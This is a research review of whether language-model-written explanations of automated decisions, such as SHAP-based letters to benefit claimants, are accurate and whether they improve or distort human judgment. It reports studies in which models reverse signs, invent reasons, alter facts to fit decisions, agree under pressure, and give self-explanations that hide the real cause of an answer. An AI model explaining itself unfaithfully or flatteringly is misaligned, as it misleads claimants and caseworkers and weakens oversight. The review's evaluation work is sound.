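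Truss and colleagues checked the texts by comparing trial versions with explanations written by experts, and by using language models to grade the output of six candidate models against answer keys. GPT-5.6 Sol made the fewest errors, and participants saw its texts unedited. The researchers do not report how many errors remained, so some of the increase in trust may have come from incorrect statements.

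The instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol also favoured a positive tone. They told it to end with how the explanation helps users, for example by reducing false positives. The circuit board text ends by reporting that such images raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Readers could not have learned this from the chart, though it may be a good reason to use the images. Trust still rose by 0.22 when the researchers left out the three charts whose texts mentioned performance. But the remaining texts came from the same instructions, so this does not rule out an effect of the tone.

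The model-choosing task in *Conversational Explanations* could be used to test whether generated texts lead people to trust the best model. Participants saw five pictures on which three image models had made identical decisions, so they could identify the best model only from the explanations. A new study could repeat the task and add generated texts for half the participants.

### Stories in place of charts

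In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested understanding with questions that had right answers. They gave GPT-4 the SHAP values behind a single prediction and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that focused on the most important inputs and ended with a summary.

In the fourth survey, 68 lay people played a bank employee reviewing a model's decisions on loan applicants. They answered four kinds of question, once with a SHAP chart and once with a story instead, and never saw the two together.

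| Question | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best gives the reasons for the verdict? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| How would a change in two inputs probably affect the verdict? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Would you grant the credit? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

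The differences on the summary question and the question about changed inputs are statistically significant, but the difference on matching statements is not. Martens and colleagues used a different applicant for each of the eight questions, so part of any gap may come from some applicants being easier to understand than others.

The 50-point gap on the summary question is the strongest evidence in either study that generated text helps people understand. It probably overstates the benefit, because the stories ended with a summary and participants could pick the option that resembled it. Even so, two thirds of the people with a chart could not identify the main reasons for a decision, and a claimant like Irene needs to know those reasons before she can dispute them.

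The results on the question about changed inputs are more doubtful. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, the correct response to such a question about a SHAP chart was "cannot tell", but Martens and colleagues marked answers against the model's actual behaviour. Some people given a story may therefore have answered correctly by drawing a conclusion that the explanation did not support.

The stories made people no more likely to agree with the model on the credit question, which might reassure an agency, but the evidence is weak. Only 68 people answered that one question, so the study could have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. The result also doesn't separate agreement with good verdicts from agreement with bad ones. It is compatible with the loan experiment by He and colleagues, where explanations raised agreement, because that experiment compared explanations with none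 and this one compared two kinds of explanation. The abstract suggests that the stories may ultimately support better decisions, but the study found no difference on its only question about a decision.

A convincing story can be wrong. Martens and colleagues print an example that describes a loan applicant as living in his own house, although the data list him as renting. In another of their surveys, lay readers found the stories convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases, and data scientists in 77.8 per cent. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct. *How good is my story?* (2024) notes that some assumptions of this kind cannot be checked against the SHAP values.

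### What an agency could claim

If Irene's agency added generated text to its dashboard, it could cite Truss and colleagues to claim that readers on average feel they understand charts better with such text. It could also cite Martens and colleagues to claim that lay readers identify the main reasons for a single prediction more often from a story than from a SHAP chart. In both cases, it would need to say that the participants were not claimants or caseworkers.

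The two studies do not show that people understand more when text appears beside a chart. Truss and colleagues added text to charts but collected only ratings, while Martens and colleagues tested understanding but removed the chart. Xuan and colleagues come closer, because their chat tool kept the chart on the screen. People who had used the full tool later answered 76.0 per cent of the questions about bar charts correctly without its help, against 49.3 per cent for those who had seen only the chart and the brief note. On questions that could be answered from the chart, the figures were 80.4 and 67.6 per cent. But the people who used the full tool had to ask it at least ten questions and spent about six minutes longer on the study. Visitors who skim a paragraph for a few seconds may learn much less.

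The agency should not present higher trust ratings as evidence that its model is sound. High clarity ratings would also be of limited use. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest well, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from them.

The agency would have to test directly whether the text helps people check decisions before claiming that it does. It could put a wrong account date in a sample file and compare how many readers find the error with the chart alone and with the text added.

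## Whether a generated explanation matches the model

GPT-4's loan story described a tenant as a homeowner, but it reads as smoothly as an accurate one, so only someone who knows the data would notice the error. How often such errors occur and whether anyone can catch them depend on how an agency produces its explanations.

An agency can have a language model put the attribution numbers for a decision into words, and an auditor can then compare the words with the numbers. The agency can also offer a chatbot that chooses an explanation tool, runs it and reports the result. Even an accurate report will mislead if the chatbot ran the wrong tool or used the wrong person's data. If the agency instead lets a language model make the decision and then asks it for its reasons, there are no ready-made numbers to compare with those reasons.

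### What a Shapley value measures

Suppose Irene's agency has another model that picks existing claims for review. It gives Daniel, also an invented claimant, a score of 0.40, against an average of 0.20. The model uses three facts about him, and SHAP divides the difference among them:

0.20 (average) + 0.18 (irregular income) + 0.07 (recent move) − 0.05 (long claim history) = 0.40

Each contribution is a Shapley value, which comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For an input *i* the formula is:

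φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! × (*n* − |S| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that does not contain *i*, and |S| is the size of that group. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S are fixed at Daniel's values and the others vary as they do among claimants in general. The second bracket is the change in that average when *i* is added to S. The first bracket weights that change by the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

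For Daniel's irregular income the calculation might look like this:

| Facts already included | Score without income | Score with income | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1/3 |
| Recent move | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1/6 |
| Long claim history | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the differences is 0.18. Irregular income has a larger effect when combined with a recent move, and the Shapley value averages over the cases with and without the move.

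The contributions and the average always add up to the score. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, measured the gap between this sum and the score and found 0.000. This makes a Shapley value a fair way to divide up a score that already exists. As with Irene's bank account, though, it does not show how much Daniel's score would fall if his income became regular. The 0.17 in the last row is an average over claimants with regular and irregular incomes, so with a regular income his score would be below 0.17, a fall of more than 0.23.

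The value also does not show that irregular income causes errors in claims, that the score is right, or that the agency may lawfully use income in this way. Developers can build a model so that its attributions hide an input it relies on. Even an accurate summary of those attributions will then mislead.

### One accurate sentence and three faulty ones

An accurate sentence for Daniel would be: "Your score of 0.40 is above the average of 0.20, mainly because your income is irregular (+0.18) and partly because you moved recently (+0.07), while your long claim history lowered it (−0.05)."

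He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, describe an automatic check for such sentences. A language model reads the text and lists each input it mentions, with its place in the order of importance, the direction of its influence and its value. Ordinary code then compares the list with the SHAP table. Three faulty sentences about Daniel would fare differently:

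| Sentence | Error | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Your irregular income, recent move and long claim history all raised your score." | The claim history lowered it | Caught, because the sign is wrong |
| "Your score is high because your income is irregular, you moved recently and you reported the move late." | The model has no input for late reporting | Caught only if the check looks for inputs missing from the table |
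| "Your irregular income raised your score most, because people with irregular incomes often hide earnings, so we may suspend your payments." | The reason and the legal power are both made up | Missed, because input, sign and rank are right |

The sentence about late reporting could also go undetected if the language model that reads it mistakes "reported the move late" for a mention of the recent move. The sentence about hidden earnings would harm Daniel most, and comparing it with the SHAP table cannot expose it, because the table contains nothing about why people with irregular incomes score higher or what the agency may do about it.

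Omissions need a separate test because a text can leave out Daniel's claim history, the only fact in his favour, and still be accurate in everything it mentions. *NEURON* measures how much of the total attribution a text covers, ignoring plus and minus signs. For Daniel the total is 0.30, so a text without his claim history would cover 0.25, or 83 per cent.

### How often the text departs from the numbers

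*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024), an early test, used GPT-4o both to write explanations and to grade them. It generated 2,197 texts from 169 SHAP explanations of predictions about house prices, students, mushrooms and malware, varying the instructions and the number of sample texts used to set the style. Without samples, the grader passed 98 to 100 per cent of the texts as accurate. With three or five handwritten samples, the texts were shorter and closer to the desired style, but the grader passed only 78 per cent. The best compromise was one handwritten sample plus one or three that software had generated and the grader had approved, which brought the pass rate back to 95 per cent.

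Some of the recorded failures were grading errors. One text correctly reported that a mushroom's broad gills and lack of odour made the model more likely to classify it as poisonous, but the grader marked the text wrong. The grader matched human labels on 48 of 50 texts, but Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on those same texts until agreement reached at least 95 per cent, so it probably does worse on new ones. Even on these 50, it marked one of the 16 inaccurate texts as accurate.

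He and Martens found errors in 31 of 100 explanations that DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote about five datasets. They chose the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement, so the usual error rate was lower. Most errors were about which inputs mattered more. The explanations gave the right order for 90.0 per cent of inputs, the right sign for 95.8 per cent and the right value for 99.0 per cent.

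The researchers then sent the detected errors to a language model for correction. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of faulty texts fell from 30 to 3 after two rewrites. (A second check of the original texts had found 30 faulty ones instead of 31.) When the researchers added a step that asked for smoother prose, 25 or 28 texts were still faulty, depending on the set-up. These requests sometimes encouraged the language model to group similar inputs or to reverse an influence that went against common sense.

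The reduction to three may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the same check guided the rewriting and counted the remaining errors, and He and Martens did not search for faulty texts that it had passed. They cite earlier work in which a similar check passed no faulty texts. They did find cases where the check reported errors in arguably accurate texts, often because of vague wording, such as calling one influence "slight" and another "minor". Claude sometimes solved this by stating which factor came second, which also helps a human reader.

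The most detailed figures come from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They took 400 unfavourable decisions about loan applicants, employees, school pupils and law school applicants, and had five language models explain each decision from its three largest SHAP values. The table gives the percentage of correct statements, averaged over the four datasets:

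| Language model | Value | Sign | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

A language model also extracted the statements for this check. The researchers read 100 texts themselves and found the model's extraction fully correct for 94.

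The percentages apply to single inputs, but each claimant's text covers three. The best of the five language models, at 98.6 per cent accuracy, would reverse the direction of at least one input's influence in roughly 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of texts, depending on whether the errors cluster in the same texts. An agency that sent 100,000 such letters a year would misinform roughly 1,400 to 4,200 people.

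In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the language model presented a fact that counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Daniel's long claim history could easily lead to this error, because it sounds suspicious but lowers his score. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, yet GPT-4o mini treated it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important input right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. Hiding employees' sex from the language model does not solve this problem, because the error comes from the figure for experience.

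Van den Bulck and colleagues also found that some generated explanations cited factors the prediction model did not use. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 27.9 per cent of its texts about pupils in poor health. Nearly half of those mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, although the instructions had stated that the prediction model did not use health. The language model also sometimes changed the facts to fit the decision, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had few.

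Accuracy scores also depend on how researchers treat missing information. Suppose a text mentions four inputs but gives a value for only one, and that value is wrong. Under the rule used by He and Martens, a missing value counts as correct, so the text scores 75 per cent. Van den Bulck and colleagues exclude missing values, so it scores zero. Under the more lenient rule, an agency could improve its score by removing figures from its letters.

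### Explanations in a conversation

A chatbot that calls explanation tools must first interpret the user's question. Becker, Schwall and colleagues, in *RIXA*, describe a prototype that translates questions into software calls. A user who asks about risk factors for heart disease gets a SHAP chart, and one who asks for the average age of patients gets a number that a data tool calculates. Users can open a record of the calls behind each answer, so an auditor could rerun them and check whether the chatbot used the right tool and data.

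The record is less useful when the chatbot answers without making a new call. In the demonstration, a user asks how their own age affects the risk, and the chatbot refers to the chart it made for the earlier, general question. That reply could be wrong for this user even if it is right on average. Becker and colleagues report no error rates.

Conversation also adds social pressure. Cano Cordoba (2026), in *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time*, lists a tendency to avoid conflict among the risks of using language models as explainers. If Daniel insisted that his long claim history must have counted against him, a chatbot with this tendency might agree whether or not it had.

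The best direct comparison of generated explanations with fixed wording is *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 20 exchanges from an earlier study in which people had asked a chatbot about predictions of credit risk and diabetes. That chatbot had answered with templates, which are prewritten sentences with gaps for the figures. The researchers had a GPT-4 model write new answers from the same information (the paper names GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another). Nine experts and eleven lay people rated both sets of answers from 1 to 5, though not everyone rated every exchange.

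| Factual correctness | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Lay people: template | Lay people: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |

Experts found the language model's answers less correct than the templates' answers, especially for SHAP. They did not find this when the model only rephrased background knowledge that was already in words. Both experts and lay people nevertheless rated the language model's answers as more coherent, plausible and useful. According to the abstract, lay people also thought them more factually accurate, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42).

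These ratings are opinions about correctness, and the study did not count errors. The experts' score of 2.35 comes from 20 ratings of five answers. Raters also disagreed widely. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the three most consistent experts reached 0.018 over all answers and 0.295 on answers about SHAP.

SHAP scored low because the language model sometimes misread the direction of the bars in its charts. The original system had flipped the axis so that positive bars always pointed towards the good outcome, but the model sometimes applied the usual convention despite instructions about the change. A clearer input might have prevented many of these errors, though agencies also adapt charts for lay readers and could have the same problem. A programmer writing a template has to get the direction right only once, whereas a language model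 can get it wrong in any explanation it generates.

### When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the agency replaces its scoring model with a language model and asks it whether to review Daniel's claim, and why. The language model doesn't come with a table of contributions to compare with its reasons, so researchers often change the question and see how the model responds.

Testers can check an explanation by adding a cue that should not affect the decision, such as a remark that a senior official finds Daniel's claim suspicious. If the remark leads the language model to recommend a review, but its explanation mentions only his irregular income, the explanation has left out a cause of the decision. Turpin and colleagues used hidden cues in 2023 and found that explanations often failed to mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write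 out their reasoning before they answer, and found that this reasoning often left out the cue too.

This test becomes less informative as language models improve, because such cues mislead them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that Anthropic admitted in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

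*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a counterfactual test, which does not need a misleading cue. It changes one factor and checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions that factor. If adding a recent move to Daniel's file leads to a review, the explanation should mention the move. It should not give the move as a reason if the decision stays the same.

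Mayne and colleagues instead tested whether an explanation helps an observer to predict other answers. They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. For each question they found a similar case that differed in at most two facts. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answer to the similar case, once with the explanation of the original answer and once without it. The researchers calculated the benefit as follows:

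Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across the 18 language models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide. Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations also help human observers, although the size of the benefit depended on which altered questions the study used.

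This is good evidence that self-explanations are useful on average, but weaker evidence that they report what happened inside the model. Mayne and colleagues also gave the observers explanations by a different language model that had reached the same answer, and these worked nearly as well. In the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the other model's. They take the difference as a sign that language models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, since the advantage appeared in all five families. But explanations from another model that had seen only the question and the answer provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

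The average also includes some bad cases. For about 6 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the language model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it drove on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. A claimant whose letter gave a neutral principle as the reason for a decision could not tell from that letter alone whether the decision depended on sex. In the income data, however, changes in sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common.

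Other work is more negative. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared language models' accounts of how inputs affected their financial predictions with SHAP values for those predictions. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, agreement was 50.0 per cent, and rose only to 57.2 per cent when the researchers asked for a rationale. The paper suggests that the language models based their accounts on what the inputs' names implied. SHAP is itself an approximation, so disagreement does not prove that a model's account is wrong, but agreement this low gives an agency no reason to rely on such accounts.

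*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to the tests themselves because a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether an explanation matches the model. Mayne and colleagues found that this randomness limited how well anyone could have predicted two of the language models they tested, but it did not explain most of the failures.

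For now, an agency could use self-explanations to find patterns worth testing. It should not put one in a letter to Daniel as the reason for a decision, because even if self-explanations match the model well on average, his may not.

### What an agency can check today

When a separate model produces the score, an agency can trace every figure in the letter. It can store the SHAP table with each letter and use ordinary code to check every number, sign and rank against the table before the letter goes out. Code suits this check better than another language model because *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes earlier research that found language models weaker at verifying numbers than at judging general quality. The code can also test whether the contributions add up to the score. If the letter lists only the three largest of 28 contributions, it should also give the combined effect of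 the other 25 so that the total matches the score.

Templates avoid most of these errors. In Daniel's letter, the program would insert "lowered your score" for any negative contribution, even if the input sounds suspicious. The letters may read stiffly, and a mistake in the template will appear in every one, but staff can find and correct it in one place. An agency that wants better prose could have a language model improve the templates and an official approve them before use.

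A consistency test generates an explanation several times and compares the versions. *NEURON* did this over 30 runs and found that its texts mentioned almost the same factors each time. Such a test exposes random errors, but it would probably have missed GPT-4o mini's treatment of work experience, because that was wrong nearly every time.

To check a claim about what would have changed the outcome, the agency has to run the model again. If a letter tells Daniel that a regular income would have lowered his score, an auditor can change that one input and see whether the score drops. If a language model makes the decision, the auditor needs to run each version many times, because a difference between two single runs could be chance. If the model recommends a review in 18 of 20 runs with an irregular income and in 5 of 20 with a regular one, income regularity clearly matters, and an explanation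 that leaves it out is unfaithful.

None of these tests covers the sentence about hidden earnings and suspended payments. An agency can keep such sentences out by barring the language model from adding its own reasons and by using only lawyer-approved text for statements about Daniel's rights or the agency's powers.

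## Persuasive and false explanations

Even if every number and sign in an agency's letters is correct, some letters will accurately explain how the model reached a wrong decision. If nobody checks the letters, some of the explanations will be false too. In either case, a caseworker or claimant has to notice the mistake. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats an explanation's utility, meaning how much it helps people with such a task, as separate from how convincing or faithful it is.

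### Neutral text also raised reliance

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year or whether a school student would pass a class. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter of them saw nothing else. The others also read GPT-4o's reasons for the prediction, written in a neutral, persuasive or extreme style, with the extreme style modelled on propaganda. One extreme explanation called a 28-year-old manager "a beacon of success and prosperity". The explanations appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether their answer was right.

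Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow GPT-4o more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (*p* = 0.44). Reliance on the prediction differed (*p* = 0.03) but did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. People who read neutral text followed GPT-4o significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction (*p* = 0.03). The increase was just short of significant with persuasive text and smaller with extreme text, perhaps because participants found the extreme style unconvincing.

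Even the neutral texts favored one answer, so an agency can't assume that neutral wording is safe. The manager in the example works only 28 hours a week, which is a reason to doubt that she earns $108,000. The neutral text mentions her hours but adds that executives often receive bonuses and stock options, although the table contains nothing about bonuses. Someone with only the table would have had to weigh the short hours without this explanation.

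As in the loan experiment, similar accuracy may hide a loss in people's ability to catch errors. In an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, people who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With explanations, people followed it more often in both cases, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. In another exploratory comparison, about 30 per cent of participants were more accurate than GPT-4o when they saw the prediction alone or with neutral text, against 22.5 per cent with persuasive text and 23.8 per cent with extreme text. This difference is not statistically significant. People also took longest to decide after extreme text, although timing started only once the full text had appeared. A new experiment is needed to confirm these findings.

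The texts date from March 2025. Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences between the styles, but did not show participants the newer texts. Another reason caseworkers may do worse than the participants is that they rarely learn so quickly whether a decision was right.

### The record before chatbots

Before language models wrote the explanations, researchers had found that explanations did little to improve accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from nine papers found by February 2022. To combine different tasks, it expressed each difference in accuracy as a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an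 effect of 0.07 means a difference of 0.7 percentage points.

| Advice with explanations compared with | Comparisons | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Range expected in other studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 | −0.59 to 0.74 |
| No help | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 | −0.54 to 1.71 |

People clearly made better decisions with advice and explanations than without any help, but adding explanations to the advice had no detectable benefit. An agency that compares staff who use "explainable AI" with staff who use no AI will therefore probably see an improvement and may wrongly credit the explanations.

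The last column matters as much as the averages because explanations could help greatly in one task and do great harm in another. An average near zero therefore does not mean that explanations never make a difference. Schemmer and colleagues also counted displays of a model's confidence as explanations in some experiments, so their average is harder to apply to written reasons.

### When the explanation defends a falsehood

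*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the explanations often supported claims that the researchers knew to be false. In it, 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could revise their rating.

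Some participants saw only a "true" or "false" label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had selected the most relevant and least repetitive explanations, so participants saw the most convincing false ones.

A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The regression includes interaction terms, and if the two figures for true headlines are such terms, the full drops are smaller, about 1.0 and 0.4 points. On either reading, the wrong label accounted for most of the change in belief.

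The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones. The difference was 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones, and Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or stir stronger emotions. A simpler possible reason is the limited rating scale. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. If most first ratings were on the correct side of the scale, false explanations had more room to change them.

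The researchers also looked for characteristics that protected people:

- People who did well on a test of resisting tempting first answers were not significantly less affected.
- People who trusted the AI more were more influenced by wrong labels, but trust did not significantly change the additional effect of an explanation.
- People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when they saw a false explanation (0.18 points, *p* = 0.02).

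Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason for the result on knowledge. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable.

The logic of the explanation did affect belief in false headlines. Suppose a false headline announces that a town will close its library. "The council voted in March to shut the building" is a logically valid reason, because the headline would follow if the reason were true. "The council has cut its culture budget twice" is invalid, because a town can cut the budget and still keep the library. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones (*p* = 0.02). For true headlines with a false explanation, the difference was not significant.

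The researchers conclude that teaching people logic could help. It might, but they varied the explanations and trained nobody, and their result on resisting tempting answers does not suggest that good reasoners were much safer. A caseworker could still use the distinction. Without looking anything up, he can see that the sentence about people with irregular incomes often hiding earnings does not prove that Daniel did. If the letter had stated that Daniel hid earnings in May, the caseworker would have had to check the records.

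Even people who are looking for falsehoods can miss them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also covers trivia questions. It lists the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, with an "honest" explanation about matte black paint. The "deceptive" explanation is that the box is bright orange, which is the actual colour of flight recorders. This error is in the trivia questions and does not affect the results on headlines.

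An organisation that wanted people to accept its decisions could also use misleading explanations deliberately.

### Length and confidence

The amount of text may be part of the problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely the answers were to be right.

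The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by comparing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer got the higher estimate. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Readers of ordinary explanations scored only 59 to 60 per cent, while the language models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 75 to 78 per cent. The models' calculations therefore contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey to readers.

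In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations of different lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the language model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some participants saw answers with no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers without reasons. But long explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent on this with long explanations and 57 per cent without reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

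Most participants lacked the expertise to correct the models. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. An experienced caseworker should do better on benefit requests, but a claimant reading about an unfamiliar rule is in much the same position as these participants.

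### The case for explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so overreliance is not an inevitable human weakness. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without help. Someone who has to reread a whole passage to verify an AI's answer about it may reasonably decide not to bother. If an explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, people should check more often and accept fewer wrong answers.

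Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person earns 10 pence for finding the right exit of a large maze, and an AI suggests the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Solving the maze alone takes effort worth 4 pence. Checking a path the AI has highlighted takes effort worth 0.5 pence, and checking a path described in words takes effort worth 3 pence. One time in five, the check exposes an error and the person has to solve the maze anyway.

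| Strategy | Expected value in pence |
|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Solve the maze alone | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Check a highlighted path | 10 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = 8.7 |
| Check a path in words | 10 − 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 6.2 |

Checking the AI's answer is the best choice when the explanation highlights a path, while accepting the answer is best when the path is described in words or there is no explanation. If a tiny maze took effort worth 0.5 pence to solve, people would do well to solve it themselves, for a net gain of 9.5 pence, and an explanation would hardly matter. If a right answer in the large maze were worth 30 pence, solving it alone would be worth 26 pence and accepting the AI's answer 24 pence, so solving it alone would be the better choice even without an explanation.

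Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument with mazes in five studies. In the first, 340 people chose between four exits with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Half also saw the AI's path highlighted. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares. It made no detectable difference in 10-by-10 mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in 25-by-25 mazes, where they had predicted a reduction. In the later studies, overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to check, and it also fell when right answers paid more.

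These results show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes made the AI's errors unusually easy to spot. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, which anyone who traced the path would see. A SHAP chart shows roughly how the model reached a score, but not whether the score is right. The 30 points for Irene's new bank account look the same whether or not her request is sound.

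The argument explains much of the other evidence. GPT-4o's paragraphs about incomes and school results offered no way to verify a prediction, so the argument implies that they would not reduce overreliance, and they did not. The same goes for the loan experiment, in which the explanations showed how the model worked but contained no new evidence about the applicants. In the headline experiment, people could reject an invalid inference by thinking about it, but they would have had to look up a factual claim to find out that it was false. The large variation in the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues would also be expected if checking is easy in some tasks and hard in others.

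The effort of checking does not explain why reliance went up in several experiments, because text that makes checking no easier should leave reliance unchanged. A plausible additional reason is that the text makes the AI seem more accurate. In the maze example, someone who came to believe the AI was right 90 per cent of the time would value accepting its answer at 9 pence. Checking the highlighted path would then be worth 10 − 0.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 9.1 pence, so its advantage would shrink from 0.7 pence to 0.1. If the person believed the AI was right 95 per cent of the time, accepting would be worth more than checking. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer text raises confidence, which fits this account.

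The argument is also hard to test unless researchers measure the effort of checking in advance. Otherwise they can explain almost any result afterwards by saying the explanation was hard or easy to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly address this in their last study, in which people valued explanations more highly when they were easier to use and when the mazes were harder. An agency could time how long caseworkers take to verify a flag with and without the explanation. If the explanation saves them no time, then under this argument it should not reduce overreliance.

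### What might reduce overreliance

Irene's caseworker could check an explanation more easily if the evidence appeared next to the claim. Instead of reading a paragraph about risk, he could see the date she opened her account beside her bank statement and spot a wrong date in seconds. He would still need other evidence to judge whether a new account is a good reason to withhold her money.

Telling people how uncertain a model is also looks promising. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a language model wrote "I am not sure" when its internal probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high. For all three language models in the study, people's confidence then matched the answers' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers made this estimate by selecting suitable responses from an experiment they had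 already run. They did not test new participants, who might react differently to a system that always matches its wording to its confidence. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment, by several of the same researchers, in which people made better decisions when they saw information about a model's uncertainty with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. An agency could tell its caseworker, for instance, that two in ten flags of this kind turn out to be correct.

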